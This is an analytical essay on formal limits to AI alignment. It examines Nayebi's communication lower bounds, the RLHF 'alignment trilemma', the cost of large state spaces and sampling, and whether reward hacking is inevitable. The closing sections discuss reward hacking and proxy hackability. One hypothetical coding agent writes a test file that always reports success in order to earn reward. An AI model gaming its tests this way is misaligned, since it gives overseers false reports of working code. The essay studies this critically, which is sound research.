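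The objective in the proof also violates the framework's requirement that objectives lie between 0 and 1, because with N agents the sum covers a range of about N/2. Dividing the sum by N/2 fixes the range but shrinks each agent's influence. With 100 agents, no single number can then change the objective by more than 0.01. Any two agents' estimates are therefore within 0.01 of each other before they communicate, so at ε = 0.01 the task requires no communication.

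If the agents share a prior, choosing a different objective would not make them need N² bits. Nayebi's upper bound relies on a theorem of Aaronson's about N agents with a common prior. With ε and δ fixed for each pair, the number of messages they need is at most proportional to N times the square of the network's diameter, which is the largest number of steps between any two agents. A network arranged around a hub has a diameter of 2 however many agents there are, so the number of messages grows at most in proportion to N. Each message can be as short as "high", "medium" or "low", so the number of bits also grows at most in proportion to N. The theorem does not settle whether agents with different priors might sometimes need N² bits.

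A weaker bound can be proved. Suppose only Alice knows a number between 0 and 1, and the objective is that number. Each of the other N − 1 agents must receive at least 5.6 bits about it. If Alice must write to each of them separately, the number of bits sent for M such objectives grows with M × N. If they can all hear the same broadcast, as they can in Nayebi's framework, one message reaches everyone and the number of bits sent does not grow with N.

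The pessimistic argument should therefore leave out its claim about the square of the number of agents (N²). This weakens it only a little, because Nayebi considers the number of objectives (M) a more fundamental bottleneck than N. Nayebi also points out that people often do not mind whether AI systems agree with each other as long as the systems agree with them, which reduces the factor from N² to N. Adding a second security officer does not make a company's coding agent much harder to align unless the new officer wants different things.

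### Whether objectives are really independent

The growth with M depends on the objectives having nothing in common. In the proof, someone who has learned the exact value of 999,999 objectives knows nothing about the millionth. Human objectives usually have something in common. For example, someone who knows Alice objects to an agent reading customers' emails can guess that she would also object to it reading their medical notes.

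Shared structure can reduce the number of bits Alice must communicate. Suppose the company has a million objectives, but each is a weighted average of the same 20 underlying concerns, such as privacy, speed and the safety of records. If everyone knows the weights, Alice only has to communicate the 20 concerns. At 5.6 bits each, this takes about 113 bits, compared with 5.6 million bits for a million independent objectives. A weighted average of scores that are each accurate to within 0.01 is also accurate to within 0.01, so she and Rob then agree on all million objectives.

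The number of values on a list is a poor guide to how much communication the list requires. Anyone can split privacy into a thousand objectives, one for each type of document, without making it harder to explain. The communication required depends on how much someone who knows part of the list still has to learn about the rest. Nayebi partly allows for this by describing the case that requires a lot of communication as an "exponentially large or high-entropy" set of values, where high entropy means that the values are hard to predict from one another. The proof requires high entropy specifically, because even a very large set of values can take little communication if they are predictable.

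Nayebi argues that the hard case is relevant because people may agree about some states of the world and disagree about others. This splits the states into many regions, each with its own dispute, much as the proof splits the problem into separate tasks. But many regions need not mean many independent objectives. If Alice accepts deletions except when there is no backup, her exception covers half of the 2⁴⁰ states in the billing task, yet she can state it in one sentence. The hard case requires disputes that no short rule can describe, and Proposition 1 does not show that human disagreements are like this.

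Structure helps less when it has exceptions. Suppose one in a thousand of the million objectives does not fit the pattern of 20 concerns. Alice needs about 20 bits to identify each of these 1,000 exceptions and another 5.6 to give its value. The total is about 26,000 bits, still a trivial amount of data. With 2⁶⁰ objectives, the same rate would leave about 10¹⁵ exceptions, too many to list. So when M is astronomically large, agreement on every objective requires a pattern with almost no exceptions, or exceptions that follow rules of their own.

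The agents also need to know the structure already. If Rob does not know how each objective depends on the 20 concerns, Alice would have to communicate up to 20 million weights, more than the original million values. Experiments are needed to test whether trained systems learn such patterns and extend them correctly to new cases. Many uses may not require so many objectives, and Nayebi expects the list for a coding agent to be short.

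### Whether pretraining supplies the bits

Pretraining is one obvious source of information about human values for language models. In this first stage of development, they learn to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. Developers train them on ratings of their answers only afterwards.

One reader of Nayebi's work argued that pretraining makes a large number of bits less of a problem. Human values could be extensive, complicated and easy to get wrong, but a model could still deduce almost all of them from its training text. Developers would then only have to give the model a pointer, meaning enough information to pick out the right set of values from everything it has learned. If the model had learned a million candidate sets, pointing to one would take only 20 bits.

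Nayebi replied that pretraining does not avoid the lower bound. A pointer is a compressed reference to one possibility among many, and it works only if the model learned to distinguish those possibilities during pretraining. Someone has to supply the bits at some stage, and the bound applies whenever that happens. The reader accepted this but answered that some bits are much easier to supply than others. Thirty trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) contain about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store.

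Both points are correct, but the objection matters more for whether alignment is practical. The bound is on the total number of bits, while practicality depends on who has to supply them and how much effort that takes. If only one bit in a million of that text were new information about what people value, there would still be a billion such bits, enough for nearly 180 million independent objectives at 5.6 bits each, without any developer answering a question. Pretraining therefore weakens the argument considerably for large but ordinary numbers of objectives. It does not weaken the argument in the exponential case, since 10¹⁵ bits would cover less than a thousandth of 2⁶⁰ independent objectives.

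A short pointer also has to point to the right values. Text includes lies, jokes and the values of people whom Alice would not want her agent to imitate. Two of the million candidate sets might give the same answer in every situation that the developers have tried, and differ only about deleting a database when its backup is damaged. Naming the right one would still take just 20 bits, but someone would first have to notice the difference. Learning Alice's values also does not ensure that a model will act on them. The lower bound does not measure either problem, because neither is a shortage of bits.

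### The alignment trilemma

A second argument about the cost of many values concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on people's ratings. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe an "alignment trilemma", according to which no RLHF system can meet three conditions at once:

- Representativeness: the system's estimate of how much people value its behaviour is within ε of the average over the whole population.
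- Tractability: the data and computing required grow no faster than a polynomial, meaning a fixed power of quantities such as the size of the problem and 1/ε.
- Robustness: when conditions change or someone tampers with the system, the average value of its behaviour stays above a set minimum with probability at least 1 − δ.

Here ε and δ measure different things from the tolerance and failure probability in Nayebi's model. Sahoo and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a company whose raters in San Francisco like direct answers, while its raters in Tokyo find them rude. If the company collects ratings from both cities, the data become inconsistent. If it then makes training more resistant to inconsistent data, the model shifts back towards the majority's preferences and loses the minority's.

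One analysis finds that achieving both representativeness and robustness takes at least on the order of κ × 2ᵈ/(ε²nδ) operations, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context, n is the population size and κ is a further factor. It estimates that this would take between 10¹⁶ and 10⁵¹ operations. It also estimates that a system needs 10⁷ to 10⁸ samples to represent the world's population, whereas current developers collect 10³ to 10⁴ from people of similar backgrounds.

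The paper claims to prove these limits, but it only states the trilemma informally and supports it with sketches that do not match the definitions. Representativeness, as defined, concerns an average, and estimating an average does not take more data for a larger population, so the definition alone does not imply a need for tens of millions of samples. If people score a system's behaviour from 0 to 1, a standard inequality shows that about 38,000 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Finding a truly random 38,000 people would be difficult, and comparing many possible systems would take more people.

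Robustness has a similar problem, because the definition allows failure in a small proportion of cases, while the argument for exponential cost assumes that the system must be prepared for the worst case. The formula also has the population size, n, in the denominator, so the number of operations falls as the population grows, which is the opposite of what Sahoo and colleagues argue. With 50 dimensions, a population of a million, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and κ = 1, the formula gives about 10¹⁶ operations, which one modern AI chip can perform in under a minute. For eight billion people, it gives about 10¹². The upper end of their range, 10⁵¹, would be impossible in practice, but it depends on a much larger number of dimensions.

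Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case reasoning "may overstate the costs", and they have not tested where current systems stand on the three conditions. Their paper is more useful as a description of a conflict that developers face than as a proof that the conflict is unavoidable. It also adds little to the case against many objectives, because the exponential term comes from the number of possible contexts, 2ᵈ, not the number of values. Nayebi's count is better evidence that having many independent objectives makes alignment harder.

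Researchers measure how well RLHF handles disagreement between users by its distortion, which is how far the average benefit to users falls short of the best average that any system could achieve. Gölz and colleagues showed in 2025 that when users have different preferences, the distortion can grow exponentially with a parameter describing how consistently people choose the option they prefer. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues later reached a more favourable view in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analysed a version of RLHF that limits how large the learned rewards can be, and concluded that RLHF is a "decent utilitarian aligner", meaning that it serves users reasonably well on average. But a system can do well on average while ignoring a minority, so this result gives little assurance that RLHF would serve the raters in Tokyo well.

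## The cost of large state spaces

People can limit an AI system to a few objectives, but they have much less control over D, the number of states a task can be in. Nayebi's post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* therefore calls the barrier from D "the bigger one to consider in practice". But most of the proofs behind this barrier describe how much work a particular method needs, and other methods can need far less.

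### Agents who can compute without limit

Theorem 1 is Nayebi's evidence that agents with different priors can reach agreement at all. It states that N ideal agents will agree on M objectives, with a total failure probability of δ, after a number of messages of at most the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term is the number of messages needed to reach a common prior. The agents exchange estimates until their beliefs are compatible with one. Each informative message refines at least one agent's knowledge partition. A partition of D states can be refined at most D − 1 times, so N agents can make fewer than N × D refinements in total. Nayebi argues that while the agents disagree, at least one refinement occurs in roughly every N messages, the number needed for information to travel around a ring, the slowest network. This gives an upper bound of about N²D messages for one task and MN²D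 for all M tasks. If the process runs to the end, every agent knows the true state, and differences between their priors no longer matter.

Once the agents have a common prior, they exchange messages until they agree, and the second term bounds the number of messages in this stage. Aaronson's theorem for many agents gives a limit of order N³/(ε²δ²) messages on a ring. Holding each pair's chance of failure to δ/N² multiplies this limit by N⁴. Dividing δ among the M tasks multiplies it by M², and repeating the whole conversation for each task multiplies it by M again.

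If the billing task has four objectives, three agents and 10¹² states, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the first term is 3.6 × 10¹³ messages and the second is 5.6 × 10¹¹, ignoring constant factors. At a million messages a second, the first stage would take nearly 14 months and the second about six and a half days. If the developer sent a third of the messages, at one every ten seconds, she would need almost four million years.

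Shorter messages do not change the result. In Proposition 4, Nayebi shows that the same limit holds when agents announce only "high", "medium" or "low", which takes two bits.

### Two states on which no message helps

A small example shows that Theorem 1 needs a further assumption. Suppose the only question is whether a backup works, and the objective is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Alice's prior probability that it works is 1/2, and Rob's is 3/4. Neither has looked at the backup, so neither has private information.

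Their estimates are 1/2 and 3/4, and will never change. In this framework, a message depends only on the states the sender considers possible. Alice considers both states possible whether or not the backup works, so she sends the same message in either case, and Rob cannot use it to rule out either state. The same is true of Rob's messages to her. No number of messages would bring them to agreement, although Theorem 1 implies that about 1.3 million should be enough when ε = δ = 0.1. Nayebi's algorithm would never leave its first stage, because it repeats that stage until a common prior fits both agents' beliefs, and none does.

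The proof wrongly claims that agents who disagree must eventually receive a "surprising" message, one that makes a partition finer. Rob may be surprised to hear that Alice's estimate is 1/2, but Rob learns only about Alice from this, not about the backup. If the description of each state included how Alice and Rob came by their priors, her estimate might be evidence about the backup. But they would need compatible priors over these larger states, so the same problem could return.

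The theorem therefore has to assume that once the agents have pooled all their information, they give the same probabilities to whatever states remain. This is automatically true if their combined information identifies the state. Their messages must also reveal that information, which estimates may fail to do. In the earlier example, Alice knows which server is live and Rob knows which one a command will erase. Alice thinks the two facts are unrelated, so she estimates a 1/2 chance that the servers differ, whichever one is live. Rob's estimate is 3/4, whichever one the command will erase. Together they know the answer, but they could announce 1/2 and 3/4 to each other indefinitely without learning it.

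This gap strengthens the pessimistic argument in one respect, since agreement can be impossible where Theorem 1 implies that it is possible but takes a lot of resources. People and AI systems may well have different expectations about things neither has observed, such as the effects of a new kind of software fault. But this problem doesn't depend on the size of the state space, since it arises even with two states.

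### Saying what you know

When the agents' combined information does identify the state, they can reach agreement with far fewer bits than the limit in Theorem 1. Each agent can tell the others which group of its partition contains the true state. A partition has at most D groups, so log₂ D bits are enough to name one, which is 40 bits for 10¹² states. Three agents doing this for four tasks would send 480 bits in total, while the limit in Theorem 1 is about 7 × 10¹³ bits if each message has two bits.

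Doubling the number of states adds one bit to what each agent sends on each task, but doubles the first term of Theorem 1. So the limit in Theorem 1 reflects how slowly estimates reveal what an agent knows, and Nayebi's agents could choose more informative messages. This also fits Proposition 1, which does not contain D.

Ideal agents instantly absorb whatever they hear, but real people need time. A language model's state includes the full record of what the model did. The model can send a ten-megabyte record in a moment, but that record contains about 1.7 million words, and a developer reading 250 words a minute would need over 100 hours to read it. The burden of a large state space on a real developer is mostly the time needed to read and understand such a record, which the number of messages does not measure.

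### The lower bounds and their conditions

A lower bound must include D to show that alignment takes more resources when the state space is large. Nayebi derives two further lower bounds by restricting the methods the agents may use.

Proposition 2 covers "smooth" methods, in which the agents' beliefs end up no further apart than they started. These methods need at least on the order of MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν is the distance between the priors. The proposition assumes ν is at most 1, and log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6 when ε = 0.01, so the ν term raises the bound from Proposition 1 by at most about 15% at that ε, and by less at smaller ε. The new bound does not contain D either.

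Proposition 3 does contain D. For the methods it covers, the minimum is of the order of

MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits.

On the billing task, with 10¹² states and priors 0.2 apart, the bound is about 7 × 10¹² bits, again ignoring constant factors. It holds under two main conditions: each bit can shift beliefs only by a limited factor, and the agents must build a common prior before doing anything else.

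If the limit on each bit is a factor of 3, Alice can be at most three times as likely to send a given one-bit message in one state as in any other. Nayebi considers this realistic because rational agents with limited computing power usually change their minds gradually. The limit fairly describes someone passing on vague impressions, but not a coding agent that has listed the contents of the backup folder and reports that the folder is empty. Under this limit, no message can ever rule out a state, so Alice would sometimes have to report an empty folder when it was full.

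Even so, slow messages do not by themselves make the number of bits needed grow in proportion to D. Suppose Alice wants to tell Rob forty yes-or-no facts, and each bit she sends is right three times out of four, which satisfies the condition. If she sends each answer 59 times and Rob takes the majority, he gets all forty right more than 99% of the time. This takes 2,360 bits, even though forty such facts can distinguish about 10¹² states.

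The factor of D must therefore come from building the common prior. A common prior has to match each agent's beliefs within every group of states that agent cannot tell apart. If Alice cannot distinguish states 1 and 2 and thinks state 1 is twice as likely, the common prior must also make state 1 twice as likely. Nayebi takes these requirements from the game theorists Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet, who call them canonical equalities. A task with D states can have about D of these equalities.

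But Proposition 3 also assumes that exactly one chain of such links connects any two states, which makes a common prior easy to find. Suppose Alice cannot distinguish states 1 and 2 and thinks state 1 is twice as likely as state 2, while Rob cannot distinguish states 2 and 3 and thinks state 2 is three times as likely as state 3. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three states match both agents' beliefs. Multiplying ratios along the chain gives a common prior for any number of states, provided no agent gives a possible state a probability of zero. So if the agents know each other's ratios, they can find a common prior without exchanging messages. Nayebi's algorithm takes every agent's beliefs as an input at this step.

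The bound makes more sense for agents who do not know each other's beliefs and would have to exchange about D ratios. That is a lot of communication, but agents need it only if they build the whole common prior before discussing anything else. Two people deciding whether to delete a file don't begin by comparing how likely they think every possible state of the project is. Nayebi accurately describes the upper and lower bounds as closely matched for this class of methods, but the bounds do not imply that agreement on a large state space requires a lot of communication in general.

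### Agreement without a common prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols*, by Collina and colleagues, describes a way for agents to reach agreement without building a common prior. The agents must be calibrated, meaning that their estimates match what happens on average. For example, when an agent gives repairs a 70% chance of working, about 70% of them work. The agents must also remain calibrated when the cases are grouped by what the other agent has just announced, so each must take account of the other's opinion to the extent that it has proved informative.

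Two agents who meet this condition agree about as quickly as Aaronson's ideal agents, and for a similar reason. The number of rounds they need does not depend on D. Whenever their estimates are far apart, the agent who speaks next can reduce its average squared error by listening to the other, and that error cannot fall below zero.

This is consistent with the two-state example, in which agents with different priors could never agree. Unlike those agents, calibrated agents have a history of outcomes. Suppose Alice and Rob work on many projects, and the backups work in half of them. Rob's estimate of 3/4 is then too high, and after a few dozen projects this would be obvious from the results. To stay calibrated, Rob would have to lower the estimate to 1/2, which is already Alice's estimate. In Nayebi's model the agents face one state and never find out whether their estimates were right.

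This work also does not conflict with Proposition 3, because the bound applies only to agents that build a common prior, and calibrated agents never do. Nayebi lists it among the methods that need no common prior and argues that the ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩ framework can include it. If so, alignment does not inherently require resources proportional to D, at least on tasks with enough feedback.

Many tasks do provide that feedback. A coding agent can predict whether a program will pass its tests and find out within minutes, thousands of times a day. But it may never find out whether a customer would have wanted a deleted record two years later. Calibration is also measured as an average over past cases, so it gives no assurance about a kind of deletion that has not yet occurred.

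### Agents that have to sample

Ideal agents' calculations take no time. Theorem 2 drops this assumption and gives Nayebi's agents two operations that each take time. An agent can score any single state it is shown and draw a random state from any agent's prior. The theorem counts people's time separately from the AI systems' time because asking people questions usually takes more resources.

Interpreting another agent's message now takes a lot of work. Suppose Alice announces 0.6. To learn anything from this, Rob has to estimate in which states she would have said 0.6. He samples B states and, for each one, works out what Alice would have announced by sampling B more states that she would then have considered possible. Alice's second announcement depends on how she interpreted Rob's reply, so to interpret it Rob has to simulate Alice simulating Rob, which adds another layer of samples. The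 agents prepare this branching structure, which Nayebi calls a sampling tree, before they send their first message.

Each message adds a layer, and each layer multiplies the number of draws by B. With ε = 0.05, the theorem requires B to be at least 800. The four-announcement conversation in the earlier four-state example would then take about 800⁴ draws, or 4 × 10¹¹.

The agents also add a little random noise to every message. Estimates based on samples are always slightly off, so without noise Rob might conclude that Alice could not have said 0.60 in some state because its own simulation of her came out at 0.61. If larger amounts of noise are less likely, with the probability falling gradually to zero, a small error in the simulation makes only a small difference to how plausible the message seems. Nayebi found that the proof fails if the probability drops abruptly, as it would if every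 amount of noise up to some limit were equally likely.

The cost in Theorem 2 follows from this. It is roughly B raised to the number of messages that Theorem 1 allows for each task, multiplied by the number of tasks and by the time each draw and score takes. The part that contains D has B raised to the power

N²D × ln(3MN²D/δ)/ln(1/α),

where α sets the width of the noise and δ is here the allowed chance of failing to find a common prior. (The published formula has the fraction inside the first logarithm upside down, which would make the exponent negative and the cost vanishingly small.) When B takes its smallest permitted value, 1/α, the whole expression simplifies to

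(3MN²D/δ) raised to the power N²D.

With two agents, one objective, δ = 0.005 and only four states, this is 9,600¹⁶, or about 10⁶⁴. With 10¹² states, it has about 60 trillion digits. Because the number of states, D, doubles with each new feature, Nayebi describes the growth as doubly exponential in the size of the task's description.

The four-state example is far easier than the real problem, since a person can list the states and solve it by hand. An agent that can draw from a prior can build a table of its probabilities by counting how often each state comes up. For 10¹² states, about 10²⁰ draws would reduce the total error in the table to around 0.0001. The agent's estimates would then be within 0.01 of the correct ones in about 99% of cases. At 10¹² draws a second, the table would take about three years to build. This is too slow for most purposes, and no person could supply the draws,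 but the time grows in proportion to the number of states, D, instead of exponentially.

Nayebi does prove an exponential minimum for methods that use sampling trees, in a result about rare states (Proposition 5). That minimum does not apply to an agent that builds a table, because such an agent does not use a sampling tree.

### A number with 19 trillion digits

The largest figure in Nayebi's paper comes from Corollary 1, which places a stricter requirement on the agents. Their conversation must be nearly indistinguishable from one between ideal Bayesians, even to an observer who knows the true state. For any yes-or-no test the observer applies to the conversation, the probability of a "yes" may differ by at most a set amount, ρ, between the agents and ideal Bayesians. Nayebi calls such agents "total Bayesian wannabes", adapting a term from the economist Robin Hanson.

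Nayebi's example has two agents, one objective and a common prior, with ε, δ and ρ all set to 1/2, a very undemanding value. Even so, the formula allows for about 10^(1.9 × 10¹³) draws and scorings, a number with about 19 trillion digits.

The example doesn't show the effect of large state spaces, because the agents share a prior, which removes the part of the formula that contains D. The number is so large because the exponent contains the 21st power of the number of agents and the sixth power of 1/(εδ), where δ is the allowed chance of failing to agree. These powers come from the steps of the proof.

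It is also an upper bound for one way of imitating ideal reasoners, so agreement may need far less work. If we ignore the computation required, Aaronson's formula gives a limit of eight messages for the same ε and δ. Agents that did not have to imitate Bayesians could do better still. For example, if both always announced 1/2 and acted on it, they would agree exactly and never be more than 1/2 away from the true value. Neither this strategy nor a tolerance of 1/2 would be useful in practice.

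The figure has also changed with the analysis. In the February 2025 version, Nayebi put the same example at about 10^(2.6 × 10¹⁰). The exponent rose more than 700-fold between the two versions, although the agents' problem stayed the same. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of how hard alignment is, but it does illustrate Nayebi's point about how much ability the theorems for ideal agents assume.

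### When a large state space is manageable

According to Nayebi, a large state space adds much less overhead if the agents start with nearly the same prior, or if their beliefs stay easy to sample from after they exchange messages.

Agents' priors can be close enough for the agents to agree from the start, yet too far apart to keep the cost in Proposition 3 low. That cost depends on Dν, the number of states multiplied by the distance between the priors. With 10¹² states, the priors would have to be within about 10⁻¹² of each other for this term to become negligible, and priors 0.01 apart would still leave a term of 10¹⁰. But before agents with priors 0.01 apart receive any private information, their estimates of an objective differ by at most half that distance, or 0.005. If their tolerance is 0.05, they already agree and don't need to build a common prior.

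This kind of agreement can break down once they learn something unusual. Suppose Alice and Rob both think that 1% of projects have no backup. Alice believes that a deletion in such a project is recoverable with probability 0.8, and Rob believes the probability is 0.1. They agree about all other projects. Their priors are only 0.014 apart, and their overall estimates differ by 0.007. But when both learn that a project has no backup, their estimates differ by 0.7.

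A common prior is also not enough for agents that use a sampling tree, as the number with 19 trillion digits shows. They need to be able to sample directly from their updated beliefs, as they can in Nayebi's example of independent yes-or-no features, where a draw takes at most one coin toss per feature. For any one objective, 38,000 draws are enough to estimate the expected value within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence. With forty features, this takes at most about 1.5 million coin tosses, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. The number of draws would be the same with six hundred features, so the size of the state space hardly matters.

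The scoring may take much longer. Someone has to judge how good each of the 38,000 states is, and at ten seconds per state, this would take one person more than four days without a break. The estimate is quick only if the AI system can do the scoring itself, which assumes that it already has an accurate model of what people want.

The shortcut also depends on what the agents tell each other. If Alice says that the backup is missing, Rob sets that feature to its known value and the rest stay independent. If she says only that exactly one of two safeguards is working, the two features become dependent, since learning that one works reveals that the other does not. An estimate such as 0.62 can make all the features she used to calculate it depend on each other, and Rob may have no quick way to sample states consistent with it. So an agent that reports its findings one by one is easier to understand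 than one that reports a score, for the same reason that stating facts took so few bits earlier.

Unlike independent coin tosses, the features of a real project are related. For example, a project with careless tests is more likely to have careless backups. Language models can handle some kinds of dependence without drawing many examples and discarding most of them. Nayebi's post gives prompting a language model as an example of the sampling that its bounded agents do. If a developer describes a project in the prompt, the model's continuations take the description into account, however unlikely it was beforehand. Sampling in the other direction is harder, such as generating typical histories of projects that ended in data loss. The model's continuations may also have the wrong frequencies, and we couldn't detect this from a theorem about ideal sampling.

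The remaining possibility is to make D smaller. A reader of the post suggested looking for situations in which a few summary variables capture everything about the state that matters, and Nayebi agreed that the task is to "compress D down to a small set of crisp, structured latents". Latents are variables that an observer does not see directly. If five yes-or-no features were enough for the billing task, it would have 32 states, and the first term of Theorem 1 would fall from 3.6 × 10¹³ messages to 1,152. But the five features have to be the right ones. If they included whether a backup exists but not whether it is damaged, a harmless deletion and a disastrous one would count as the same state, and Alice and Rob could agree perfectly about that state without noticing the difference.

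## Rare states and whether reward hacking is inevitable

A short list of features can fail to reveal a disastrous state, and so can random sampling if the state is rare enough. In Proposition 5, Nayebi proves a minimum number of samples that agents need when their priors differ only about a rare state. In the AAAI version, Nayebi infers from this that reward hacking is "globally inevitable". The proposition is correct, but the inference needs further assumptions about what a system optimises and which states it can reach.

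### A state that samples miss

Nayebi's proof uses a task with D states, one of which is special. Rob thinks the special state is impossible and the others are equally likely. Alice gives the special state a probability of ν/2 and divides the rest equally among the others, so their priors are exactly ν apart. The objective is 1 in the special state and 0 elsewhere, so its expected value is 0 for Rob and ν/2 for Alice. Nayebi sets ε to ν/8 and δ to 1/4.

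Alice estimates her expected value by drawing L states from her prior and announcing the fraction that were special. If none were, she announces 0, which is too low by ν/2, or four times the tolerance. The probability that every draw misses is

(1 − ν/2)ᴸ ≥ 1 − Lν/2.

This can be as low as 1/4 only if L is at least 3/(2ν). For a state that Alice expects once in a thousand cases, ν is 0.002, so this bound requires at least 750 draws. The exact minimum is 1,386, because the inequality is not tight. The special state in this proof is the best one, but replacing the objective f with 1 − f makes it the worst and changes nothing else.

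If Alice draws too few samples, she announces 0, which is also Rob's estimate, so they appear to agree. If she draws enough, she announces about ν/2, but Rob still thinks the state is impossible. The proposition therefore covers only the work Alice needs to do to report her own view accurately, before any attempt to reconcile it with Rob's.

Nayebi gets a sample count exponential in D by setting ν to about e^(−D). A large state space does not by itself make states that rare. If all D states are equally likely, 1/ν grows only in proportion to D. In the earlier example, with forty features each present 1% of the time, D is about 10¹² and the rarest state has a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰, or roughly D^(−6.6). For the same D, e^(−D) has more than 400 billion zeros after the decimal point.

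### When a rare state matters

At a fixed tolerance, agents with priors this close may need no samples, since their first estimates differ by at most half the distance between their priors. With 40 states, e^(−D) is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so Alice's and Rob's first estimates differ by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. If ε is 0.05, they already agree. The proof sets ε to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, so they count as disagreeing.

New information seldom changes this if both of them receive it. The probability that their estimates then differ by more than ε is at most ν/ε. With ν = 2 × 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.05, this is one in 25,000, which would satisfy most choices of δ. But the exceptions can be exactly the cases where the hazard is present, so meeting the criterion gives little assurance about those cases.

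The bound matters when a rare state carries such a large loss that ε has to shrink with it. Suppose the company loses $1 billion if its agent wipes the only copy of the customer database, and loses nothing otherwise. If losses are scaled from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.05 would let Alice's and Rob's expected losses differ by $50 million per task. Alice thinks the disaster happens once in a million tasks and Rob thinks it never happens, so her expected loss is $1,000 per task and his is zero. If each task earns the company $500, the agent is worth using by Rob's estimate but not by Alice's.

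A sensible tolerance might be $250, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on the scale. These are the proportions in Nayebi's proof, with ν = 2 × 10⁻⁶. Alice needs about 1.4 million draws to have a 75% chance of seeing the disaster at least once. To estimate her expected loss within $250 with the same confidence, she needs about 21 million. A computer could easily do this if it could score the states itself, but a person spending ten seconds on each would need nearly seven years.

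The example also limits how rare a state can be and still matter. With a tolerance of $250 and a maximum loss of $1 billion, a disaster with a probability below one in four million changes the expected loss by less than the tolerance. The number of samples therefore depends on the ratio of the loss to the tolerance, not on D. When D is 100, a state with probability e^(−D) would matter only if the loss were at least about 7 × 10⁴⁵ dollars. This reasoning doesn't apply to an unlimited loss, but an unlimited loss wouldn't fit on Nayebi's scale from 0 to 1.

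Alice could also look for the hazard directly. Suppose one project in a thousand has no backup, and the agent wipes the database in one in a thousand of those. If she samples only projects without backups, she needs 1,386 draws instead of 1.4 million for a 75% chance of seeing the disaster. Proposition 5 does not cover this method because the agents in it can draw only from a whole prior. Nayebi similarly recommends adversarial sampling of "safety-critical slices" of the state space, each with its own ε and δ. The method works only for hazards that someone has thought of, such as missing backups.

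### From missed states to reward hacking

Proposition 5 is about an incorrect estimate and doesn't involve optimisation. For reward hacking to follow, the system must be able to reach the missed state, the measured objective must score that state too highly, and training or search must find it.

These conditions can easily occur together, because a system that optimises a score can make a rare state common. Suppose the company rewards its agent when the billing tests pass. In one project in a million, somebody has replaced the tests with a file that always reports success. Developers who check their reward on 38,000 random projects have a 96% chance of never seeing this. But the agent can write such a file itself, and if training rewards that, it may do it in every project, however rare these files were originally. This is a good reason to take Nayebi's conclusion seriously, but it depends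 on what the agent can do and how developers train it, which the proof doesn't model.

Nayebi also argues from Proposition 3 that reward hacking happens even to agents with unlimited computing power. That proposition gives a minimum number of bits that agents must send if they build a common prior in a particular way. Agents who send too few will fail to agree on the hardest tasks, but that is different from exploiting a faulty reward.

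Reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in the sense that no finite sample covers every bad state of every possible task. This does not imply that a system will hack its reward on any given task, or that it will do much damage if it does.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compared the true reward with a proxy, which is the reward the system actually optimises. They call the two rewards hackable if switching from one policy (a rule for choosing actions in each state) to another can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Their model assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that do not depend on earlier history.

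In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally is unhackable, even though it gives no reward for the kitchen, because switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never leaves the owner worse off.

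This no longer holds if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 from the second proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing from the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a system can vary its probabilities freely, even within a small range, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. To see why, we can represent each policy by its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A reward function then ranks policies by how far they lie in one direction. If the directions for two rewards differ even slightly, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. The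 result still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

The theorem depends only on whether a reversal exists, so it applies equally to a proxy that is wrong by one part in a billion and to a very bad one. It also counts harmless reversals. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing agent that might have solved climate change instead, which would score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, but which the agent is very unlikely to find. They accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who optimised deliberately imperfect proxies and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

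According to a second, more positive theorem, any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward and does not score them all equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, suppose an agent faces a single decision and has only three possible policies: never delete a file, delete it half the time, or always delete it. Any reward that distinguishes these policies must rank them in that order or in reverse, so such a proxy can only match the true reward's ranking or reverse it.

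Even the corrected theorem gives limited reassurance. A computer stores a neural network with finite precision, so the network has only finitely many possible policies. But these policies may be so close together that an unhackable proxy has to be almost the same as the true reward. The theorem also does not provide a way to find such a proxy.

A less strict definition makes stronger guarantees possible. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, for which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. It counts optimising the proxy as reward hacking only if the true reward falls below the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired rewards cannot be hacked in this sense. This guarantee would stop a self-driving car from driving worse than typical humans, but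 the car might still game its reward while driving slightly better than them.

### Errors in a model of the world

An agent can also go wrong with a perfect reward if it plans using an inaccurate model of what its actions do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. It proves that when an agent can freely vary the probabilities of its actions, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in their true order or all policies have the same value, either in the model or in reality.

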